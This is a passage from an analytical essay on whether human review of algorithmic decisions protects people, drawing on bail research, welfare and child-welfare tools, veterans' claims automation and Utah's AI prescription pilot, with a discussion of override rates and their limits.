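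A tool that officially only advises has a similar effect in a welfare office, because a wrong decision is never officially the tool's. Suppose a caseworker signs a refusal that Avola recommended using out-of-date data. The refusal counts as her decision, even though she didn't choose the tool or the database or set her own caseload. In the city that de Troya and colleagues studied, complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody analyses the complaints together, a faulty rule that affects hundreds of applicants will look like hundreds of separate mistakes by caseworkers.

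This weakens the argument that a signature gives the claimant someone who answers for the decision, because the person who signed may have been unable to prevent the error. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes that accountable officials need both room for discretion and something to lose if they misuse it. People in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but no room for discretion. This describes a caseworker much better than a judge, who has real freedom to depart from a score.

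Green's main example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who said the investigation was at fault rather than the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

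Experiments give the idea some support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to consider a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. This held even when they were asked to imagine being that human. Earlier results are mixed, however. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

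Green's claim is about managers and vendors, and neither the bank experiments nor the driving experiments test it directly. To do that, researchers would have to ask people how much they blame an agency's leaders for a wrongful refusal when a caseworker has signed it and when one hasn't.

Elish notes that crumple zones don't always form, and that they are most likely just after a highly publicised accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, but the public didn't learn of this until nearly two years after the first one. By then, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrongful benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly, so the blame may reach people higher up. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal led the national government to resign, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts. But few errors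 become scandals of that size. An ordinary wrongful refusal leads at most to a complaint about one case, and the caseworker has to answer for it.

### Approval before adoption

Governments might drop human sign-off if it protects so few people, but that could leave people worse off. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who used the AI assistant Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it said something completely different from the original. If she hadn't read it, the person might have received the wrong care plan. This is a single second-hand story about a summary, so it can't establish how often review works, but it is an example of the harm that removing review could cause.

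Green rejects simply removing human oversight. He wants to move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution, and to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish a written justification. Some uses would be off limits altogether. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

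| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would also need evidence that they can. Green suggests running laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring its use after adoption. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. His models include an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. If leaders adopted a flawed tool without evidence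 that staff could oversee it, they would no longer be entitled to blame the staff.

Amsterdam tried something similar with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, asked the city to stop in March 2022, but the city went ahead. In the first tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. Developers reweighted the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

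Then, in 2023, the city piloted the model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot the model was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The city abandoned it after working on it for five years and spending hundreds of thousands of euros.

The pilot revealed problems that officials had missed when they approved Smart Check. This supports Green's demand for evidence, but also suggests that laboratory tests would not be enough, because the tool had looked fair before it was used on real applicants. A live trial, however, exposes people to a tool that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Requiring binding public approval might have stopped the project earlier, since the Participation Council could only advise. But stopping it would have left the old process in place, and the city's own figures showed that caseworkers were biased too, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals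 and women more often.

Approval can also become a formality. In the city that de Troya and colleagues studied, aldermen already use risk assessments to approve or reject algorithms before deployment. An assessment like Avola's, with no error figures, gives them little basis for a decision. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, warned that the thinking behind municipal registers encouraged "ethics theater". Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, supports this warning. The entry was last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot, but still describes the model as better than staff at selecting applications to investigate.

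### What would prove Green wrong

An agency could test the premise that reviewers can't do the job. It could randomly assign some cases to the model alone and others to the model plus a reviewer with a normal caseload, then have independent experts re-examine both groups. If the reviewed cases contained fewer errors, weighted by how much harm each kind does, Green would be wrong about that workflow. One such result would not overturn his claim about most workflows, but it would be the kind of evidence his own scheme requires, so it would count in favour of keeping the reviewers.

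His premise about legitimacy is empirical too, and he has less evidence for it. He relies mainly on what agencies, vendors and courts have said in defence of their tools, which doesn't show what they would have done had they been unable to cite human review. Researchers could ask city councillors to vote on proposals that are identical except that half include human sign-off. If the councillors approved both kinds equally often, sign-off would not be what persuades them.

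The premise about blame would be false if courts, employers and the press held leaders and vendors responsible just as often when a reviewer had signed off as when nobody had. The premise does not depend on reviewers doing their job badly. Green thinks that even reliable oversight would leave leaders with too little accountability for choosing the system.

He also notes that critics of facial recognition and predictive policing consider these tools unjust even when they are accurate, and he argues that a competent reviewer would only make them harder to oppose. Counting errors could not refute this argument, so anyone who disagrees has to defend the tools themselves.

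## The view that the model should decide where it is more accurate

Green limits full automation to decisions that need little discretion. A bolder view is that a model should decide wherever it makes fewer or less harmful errors than an official would, even if the decision has traditionally called for judgement. Agencies would then keep only the reviewers who improve the outcome.

Supporters can point to how much human decisions vary. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though cases were assigned at random. Other studies suggest that judges sometimes lean against their previous decision, as if grants and refusals had to even out. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* identifies the time of day as another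 irrelevant influence. A fixed scoring formula gives the same file the same score every time. Language models may lack this advantage, since they can answer the same question differently on different runs.

Review also takes time, and officials often have little of it. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) report in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that American jails take in more than 10 million people a year after arrest, and that judges usually make the first decision about release within a few minutes. They argue that a tool should be compared with unaided human judgement, not with perfection. Reviewers can also make a good proposal worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges in the bail courts they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

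### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for this view. It studies bail because the judge's task is mostly prediction. After an arrest, the judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and the answer depends on what the defendant would do if released.

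The data cover arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), which later used the same records, reports that 758,027 of about 1.46 million cases involved a decision about release. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

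In the simulations, using the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city could not achieve both in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* reports a corresponding fall in rearrests of only 11.1%.

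At roughly the rates Rambachan and Ludwig report, judges jailed about 280 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 109 of the 720 they released missed court. At best, the model could have reduced missed appearances to about 82 while jailing the same number of defendants, or reduced the number jailed to about 163 with no more missed appearances.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the pattern in the judges' mistakes. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from every level of risk, rather than just more of the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

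Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. This is probably because such a model copies a judge's general habits but not the judge's inconsistency from one case to the next. The result strongly supports the claim that inconsistency causes harm.

The model could achieve the simulated gains while also reducing racial disparities. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the disparate impact of judges' release decisions.

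### Unseen outcomes and unrecorded aims

Researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases him. This is the *selective labels* problem. Suppose ten defendants have identical records, but the judge notices that four of them seem confused about when to come back. The judge jails those four and releases the other six, one of whom misses court. A researcher who applied this one-in-six rate to all ten would expect one or two to miss court if a model released them all. If three of the four jailed defendants would have missed court, the true number is four.

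Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because New York assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. Since the two groups of defendants should be similar, the model can start with the defendants the lenient judge released and jail the 20 it ranks as riskiest.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
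|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 80 | 16 |
| Strict judge | 60 | 10 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 20 more | 60 | 7 |

The model now releases as many people as the strict judge, with fewer failures, and the researchers know what all 60 of those people did. But they can't use this method to learn what would happen if the model released someone whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try several assumptions about what the judges might have noticed, so part of the simulated gain depends on those assumptions.

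The other obstacle is that a judge may have aims that the researchers leave out, which economists call *omitted payoffs*. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and is raising two children alone, while another has a 20% chance and no dependants. Jailing only the second is a mistake if attendance is all that matters, but not if the judge also cares about the children. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their gains held up when they checked for concerns about defendants' jobs and marriages, but researchers cannot check for every aim a judge might have.

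Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that gives judges more benefit of the doubt, allowing for the possibility that a judge favours some kinds of defendant, such as the young, and has private information about any of them. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40% of whom miss court, and jails another group of the same age and race, and the record of more lenient judges implies that at most 25% of the jailed group would have missed court. Neither private information nor a preference about age or race can then justify both choices.

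Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases. At least five of them (20%) made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. The number rose to eight when the researchers assumed that judges' preferences depended on race and whether the charge was a felony, rather than on race and age. A judge who cares directly about something other than these characteristics, such as family circumstances, could still fail the test without mispredicting anything.

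All the largest mistakes concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Every judge passed the test on defendants in between. In Rambachan's simulations, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it was better to replace judges with a model where they made systematic mistakes than to leave every decision to them. The benefits of replacing them in every case were less certain. Rambachan and Ludwig found that, over a middle range of assumptions about the harm of jailing someone needlessly, full replacement brought no improvement or made the worst-case result worse.

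So even this favourable evidence supports automating only some bail decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig treat full automation as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep the final say. New York changed its bail law in 2019, and the results may not hold under the new rules.

### The tools that courts actually use

Courts mostly use much simpler tools than the model in the simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system used for criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American bail tool, adds up points for nine factors.

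Researchers usually measure these tools by their *AUC*, or area under the curve. The AUC is the probability that a tool gave a randomly chosen defendant who missed court a higher risk score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool in the middle of that range gives the higher score to the wrong defendant in about three of every ten such pairs.

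The deployed tools do not seem to be much worse at ranking people than the models in the simulations. The model that Rambachan and Ludwig trained on the New York data had an AUC of only 0.69, although AUCs from different places are not strictly comparable. This suggests that the simulated gains come less from exceptionally accurate prediction than from consistency. The simulation applies a mediocre ranking to every case in the same way, whereas a judge in court may ignore it. Trials have produced separate evidence on whether judges decide better with such advice.

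Even with a good ranking, someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail or bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions and more often called for unnecessary cash bail. An agency therefore can't cite the New York results to justify a different tool and needs a comparison between its own tool and its own staff.

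### Automating only favourable decisions

A more cautious version of the view lets the model approve cases but not refuse them. The agency sends every other case to a person, so nobody receives an adverse decision without human review. Reviewers also have more time for each case. Suppose an agency has enough reviewers to spend five minutes on each of 10,000 claims. If the model approves 7,000, they can spend almost 17 minutes on each of the rest, provided the agency doesn't cut reviewers' jobs. Managers in the ICO's hiring study often gave most of their attention to high scorers instead.

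This version would use only half of Rambachan's finding, because the model could release the lowest-risk defendants but not jail the highest-risk ones. It also works poorly where people compete, since offering one applicant a job means refusing another. Reviewers who know the model has already cleared the easy cases may treat everyone left as suspect, in which case a referral would act much like a proposal to refuse.

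Medicine has gone furthest in letting software act without a clinician. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result are screened again in a year. The specialist can correct a false positive, but no one reviews the negative results to catch missed cases.

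Utah is testing a similar arrangement for repeat prescriptions. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an AI agent from Doctronic can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox*, the agent can renew only medicines the patient already takes, for 30 to 90 days, and no controlled substances. If it detects a clinical concern, a clinician takes over. The law does not normally allow this, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA signalled it would not intervene.

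The state planned to reduce supervision in stages. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, then review decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean far more checks in advance. The difference matters because a patient may have taken the drug before a later review. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

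In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with six or seven proposed renewals for every 100 requests. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the state has started an independent review. When these results came out in May 2026, the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a doctor had to approve every renewal.

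Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wants the pilot halted. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered the board's concern about unsupervised renewals by pointing out that a physician was approving every one, which is reassuring only about the first stage. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials also considered whether the system should need access to the health records held by a patient's regular provider. The argument from unusual facts applies here too. A patient may not mention the test result that makes her usual medicine dangerous, so a renewal isn't always favourable to her, even though she asked for it.

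### What a sanction is for

Someone could accept all this evidence and still object that accuracy does not settle the purpose of a sanction. A bail decision depends mostly on a prediction, and later events can show whether the prediction was right. A court that sentences a thief may also want to punish him in proportion to the theft and deter others. Even with a perfect forecast of who will steal again, the court would still have to decide how long a sentence he deserves. Similarly, an employer could not use a forecast alone to decide whether a worker deserves dismissal for something she has already done.

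The best reply is to limit this view to questions of fact, such as whether Martin under-reported her pay. Experts can check the answer against her pay slips, so accuracy is a fair standard for whoever gives it. How severely to penalise under-reporting is a question of value, which legislators can answer in advance for everyone.

Even a purely predictive system needs such a choice. If the only harms are missed court dates and needless detention, jailing everyone with a risk above 20% makes sense only if a missed date is four times as bad as jailing someone who would have returned to court. If the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. Each judge now in effect sets a private threshold, and the New York judges did not apply theirs consistently. If the threshold were public, voters could at least dispute it.

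This reply works for fixed penalties and fairly narrow predictions. It works less well for a dismissal, where the employer may have to weigh provocation, long service and an apology, and no rule could list every relevant circumstance beforehand. It also doesn't address the argument about answerability, since a model can't be held answerable for a penalty however rarely it errs. A defender of the model could propose letting penalised claimants appeal to a person, but the penalty might take effect before the appeal.

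## How often reviewers change what the model proposes

American judges often reject the outcome a risk score suggests, but Polish employment advisers and Spanish police officers have reportedly almost never changed what their systems proposed. So reviewers merely approve proposals in some institutions but not in others. The strongest field studies all concern statistical scores, so their results may not apply to language models that write the decision and its reasons.

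### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied felony sentencing in Virginia after the state introduced risk scores. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the tool's designers expected did not appear.

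A judge who overrides a risk score may accept its prediction but reject the sentence it implies. For example, youth tends to raise the predicted risk of reoffending, but a judge may also see it as a reason for mercy.

A tool can also influence reviewers who often override it. Suppose a tool recommends keeping 100 offenders out of prison. The judge would have imprisoned 50 of them without the tool, but imprisons 40 after seeing its recommendations. The tool has kept ten people out of prison, even though she overrode 40% of its recommendations.

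Across the research on American courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override risk scores, and that the scores have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In one of the better tests, a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor bail tool, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that giving judges the assessment had little overall impact on their decisions. This is good evidence that judges don't simply follow the scores they see.

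Overrides can still do harm. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) examined a Kentucky bail reform that tied recommended outcomes to risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendation and imposed harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

A single override rate for the whole state would have hidden this. If judges imposed harsher conditions on 30 of 100 Black defendants and 10 of 100 comparable white defendants, the combined rate would be 20%, the same as if they had done so to 20 defendants in each group.

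### Employment advisers and police officers

Advisers reportedly very rarely changed the group that Poland's three-group system assigned to a jobseeker. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes, so the low rate reflects what managers allowed as well as what advisers thought.

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man who has been violent towards his partner or former partner will attack her again. Police officers use the estimate to decide how much protection she needs, and they too reportedly change it very rarely. This might be because the estimates are usually right, or because officers fear being blamed if they change one and the man attacks again.

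The police could separate these explanations by asking officers to rate a sample of cases before seeing the score, then checking how often they kept a score that differed from their own rating.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Staff at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a model shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault caused the model to display some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used these errors to test whether staff followed a score even when it was wrong.

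Lee and colleagues report that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misjudged the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. This pattern is stronger evidence of real review than a high override rate would be, but it does not mean that staff caught most of the errors. The fault that produced the wrong scores may also have made some of them clash visibly with what staff knew about a family. An error built into the model, such as giving too much weight to past use of public services, could be harder to notice because it would affect similar families in the same way.

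Discretion at this hotline also affected racial disparities differently than it did in Kentucky. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9% with the workers' judgement, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone.

In a laboratory study, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, the opposite of what happened at the hotline when recommendations were wrong. Adding a human monitor made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate. These results fit Green's argument that the promise of review can win acceptance for a system without making it safer.

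The two results may differ because the hotline staff knew more than the laboratory participants. Hotline staff are experienced and hear the allegations from the caller. Laboratory participants usually know little beyond what the experimenter tells them, so they may have no independent reason to doubt a bad recommendation. If this explanation is right, reviewers who see only the proposal and a short summary will behave more like the laboratory participants. But the studies differ in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation directly.

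### Admissions officers and arbitrary differences in scores

In the 2022 university admissions experiment, the score did not propose admission or rejection, so officers had no proposal to override. Lee and colleagues could only test whether decisions changed with the score. Deliberately showing officers misleading scores would have been unethical, so the researchers relied on disagreements between two similarly accurate models, one trained on one year of applications and the other on two. The officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

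The more detailed results fit the lack of a clear average effect. If officers were following the displayed score, larger differences between the two models' scores should have had larger effects. When the second model's score was four points higher than the first's, displaying the higher score raised the chance of admission by 3.7 percentage points, but when it was five points higher, displaying it lowered the chance by 4.7 percentage points. These groups had only 573 and 251 applicants, and the reversal looks much more like noise than an effect of the score.

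The researchers also found no clear effect among the applicants with the best chance of admission, who had received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. They found none in any demographic group they examined either. None of this shows that the officers were checking the models for errors, which reviewers are expected to do under laws on human oversight.

Both models had learned to predict the university's own past admissions decisions. Because such a model imitates officers, it will often agree with them even if they never look at its output. An agency that trains a model on its caseworkers' old decisions could therefore see a very low override rate even if reviewers aren't rubber-stamping its proposals. The model could also repeat the caseworkers' old mistakes without anyone objecting.

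In a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, advisers also seem to have used a model as one source among several. Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Discretion in the Loop* that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using information that the algorithm did not have.

### The record on veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has faced repeated criticism over automation in its benefits system, including from an employee it dismissed. In *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, Santiago (2026) writes that the employee joined the VA in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability decisions. The department expected a tool called the Claims Attribute API (CAAPI) to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour costs. The employee reported that the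 tool made wrong predictions. He analysed 716,000 claims and found that it slowed processing by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims.

He published his concerns in April 2021 in a blog post that the VA had approved. By his account, the VA then put a new version into production without changing the underlying classifier. It withdrew the tool that July because the model probably did not reduce waiting times, and dismissed him the same month despite rating his performance "Fully Successful".

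On 22 September 2026, a federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case. The court decided only that his allegations were detailed and plausible enough for the employment board to hear them. It did not rule that the tool was defective or that the VA had retaliated against him. The VA's reason for withdrawing the tool supports his main claim, that the tool failed to save time.

None of this shows how often staff overrode CAAPI. The delays might have come from staff finding and correcting wrong predictions, or from claims going to the wrong place and waiting there.

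Later VA tools provide better evidence on human review, but still no override rate. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by the VA's inspector general, describes an office that the VA set up in October 2021 to automate parts of its benefits work. In December 2021, the VA introduced a system that collects blood pressure readings from medical records and summarises them for staff, who make the final decision. Fox News reports that the inspector general found several incorrect decisions caused by incomplete data. A reviewer who reasons correctly from an incomplete summary can still reach the wrong decision, and nobody would record an override.

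FedScoop reported that Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. At the same hearing, Thomas (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The testimony, *VA Disability Benefits*, cites an inspector general's findings on automated decisions about benefits for the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. The inspector general found legal or procedural problems in almost all the decisions and letters, especially with legally required notices.

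A correct decision can come with a defective letter, so that finding does not mean that almost all the families received the wrong outcome. But the VA's own quality staff agreed that the errors the inspectors identified were real, according to VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). Orifici's assurance concerned disability claims rather than death benefits, so it doesn't contradict the inspectors' findings.

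His assurance also doesn't cover what the employee does before deciding. In July 2024 the inspector general received an allegation that a manager in Philadelphia was letting a senior employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. Even at 200 a day, someone working eight hours without a break would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The resulting report, VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), put the number of inaccurately authorized decisions in the thousands. Each decision was a document that set out an outcome and the reasons for it, and a trained employee had formally approved each one, whoever or whatever drafted it.

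This matters more as drafting becomes easier. Thomas notes that the VA expects generative AI to be capable of "preliminary adjudication", among other tasks. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (November 2026) reported that employees were still raising concerns about an existing automated tool because, in their view, its mistakes can delay or deny benefits.

### How to recognise nominal review

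Outsiders rarely have the data to tell whether review is real or a formality. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compared six American systems, including Michigan's MiDAS, the Allegheny hotline tool and a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County. He used 52 documents to reconstruct how each system worked at two or three points in its history. To judge whether human oversight was real, he looked for records of how often reviewers rejected recommendations, rather than relying on what the rules allowed.

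Override rates are a sensible place to start, because an agency can easily give staff a written power to override. However, Allegheny County was the only place where published override figures confirmed that staff used their judgement. Agencies have more reason to publish numbers that make a system look successful. New York's labour department, for instance, publicised a figure of more than $36 billion in prevented fraud. When the state comptroller audited the system, the department could not document the figure and refused to give the auditors the data they needed.

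Dedyaev also considers when the person gets involved. In Allegheny County, staff form a judgement with the score in front of them, while in other systems a person checks an outcome the algorithm has already produced. He argues that Green's criticism applies to the later check but not to the earlier judgement. This is plausible, because it is easier to use a score as one piece of evidence than to reverse a finished decision. But the override evidence comes from one county, and Dedyaev coded all the cases alone, so the distinction needs testing elsewhere.

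The absence of rejections should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that review is careless, because an accurate model that applies clear rules should produce few overrides. An auditor could re-examine a random sample of approved cases and count how many a careful reviewer would have changed. Finding ten serious errors in 200 approved cases would be much more informative than a 99% approval rate.

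### Why override rates differ

Judges have the authority to reject a score, and they hold public roles in which people expect them to exercise judgement. A Polish employment adviser answered to a manager who might have forbidden changes. Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not My Responsibility*, found that people can shift responsibility away from themselves more easily when they work with algorithms that restrict their autonomy. This supports the idea that independence matters, but judges and advisers also differ in training, workload and the kind of decision they make, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap independence explains.

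The Home Office requires reviewers to give a justification when they override IPIC but not when they accept its recommendation, so overriding takes more work. In Allegheny County, though, staff rejected wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Extra work therefore doesn't always stop reviewers who have a good reason to disagree. It might do more to discourage those who have only a vague doubt and many other cases waiting.

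An override may also use up something scarce. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from a standing rule only a limited number of times, for instance because each departure takes up a housing place or attracts a manager's attention. If she has $k$ overrides left and $\tau$ cases to go, including the current one, she should use an override only if the benefit is at least

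$$\mathcal{T}_{\tau,k} = V(\tau-1,k) - V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

$V$ is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining cases, given the number of overrides she has left. The threshold is therefore the benefit she would lose later by having one fewer override.

Suppose a reviewer has two cases and can override the model in only one. Half of all cases gain nothing from an override, and the other half gain 10 points on average. Saving the override for the second case is therefore worth 5 points on average, so she should use it on the first case only if that case would gain at least 5. If it would gain less, she may knowingly leave a worse outcome in place because she expects the override to help more in the second case.

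How often a reviewer should intervene depends on how the gains are spread across cases. If a few cases would benefit enormously, she should save her overrides for them, but she has less reason to wait if most would benefit by similar amounts.

The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from the usual rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and their exceptions shifted towards whichever service had places opening up. A household's chance of an exception may therefore depend partly on when it asks for help, an inconsistency of the kind that supporters of automated decisions complain about.

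But the caseworkers were not responding to a model's proposal. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain the pattern over the week and the year. The study is therefore better evidence that scarcity affects caseworkers' discretion than that it affects how they respond to a model.

The form of the proposal probably matters too. Arbitrary changes in a bare score had no detectable effect on the admissions officers, but Wilson and colleagues (2025) found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that biased hiring recommendations from language models altered people's decisions. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of replacing a number with a recommendation. Researchers could isolate it by giving all reviewers the same cases and the same model conclusions,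 presented to some as a score, to others as a recommendation and to the rest as a complete draft.

### What an override rate cannot show

An override rate does not show whether reviewers corrected the right cases or how much was at stake. The two reviewers who each overturned 500 of 10,000 sanctions are an example of the first problem. The model by Pokharel and colleagues illustrates the second: doubling the benefit of every possible override also doubles the caseworker's threshold, so she intervenes exactly as often as before. Two offices could both override 5% of proposals even though a family harmed by a mistake loses a week's food money in one and its home in the other.

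The rate also depends on which changes the software counts as overrides. A reviewer who corrects a date in a drafted refusal has changed the model's text, but the claimant still loses her benefit. One who reduces a penalty from ten weeks to nine has changed the outcome without questioning whether the claimant did anything wrong. An agency's reviewers will appear more independent if it counts both as overrides than if it counts only reversals. This choice could change the reported rate a great deal when language models draft whole letters, because reviewers can edit them line by line.

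Reviewers may also use their discretion at steps that nobody measures. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, observed a large urban police department and a criminal court. Staff often resisted the algorithmic tools, and where the tools were adopted, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work. Similarly, an adviser who is not allowed to change a jobseeker's category might record the jobseeker's answers so that the model proposes the category the adviser wants. The agency would then log an approval, although the adviser had determined the outcome before the model proposed it.

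## Whether decisions improve when a person can depart from the model

A reviewer can override a model often, and for sensible reasons, without improving decisions. To tell whether she improves them, one has to compare the accuracy of the reviewer alone, the model alone, and the two together.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 benefit claims right, and a caseworker working alone gets 75 right. When she sees the model's proposals, she accepts 81 of the 90 correct ones and rejects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so she gets 85 claims right. The proposals improve her decisions, but the agency would do even better by letting the model decide, because she corrects four of its errors and introduces nine.

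More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the model is right. If the reviewer reaches the right decision with probability $a$ when the model is right and $b$ when it is wrong, their joint accuracy is

$$C = pa + (1-p)b$$

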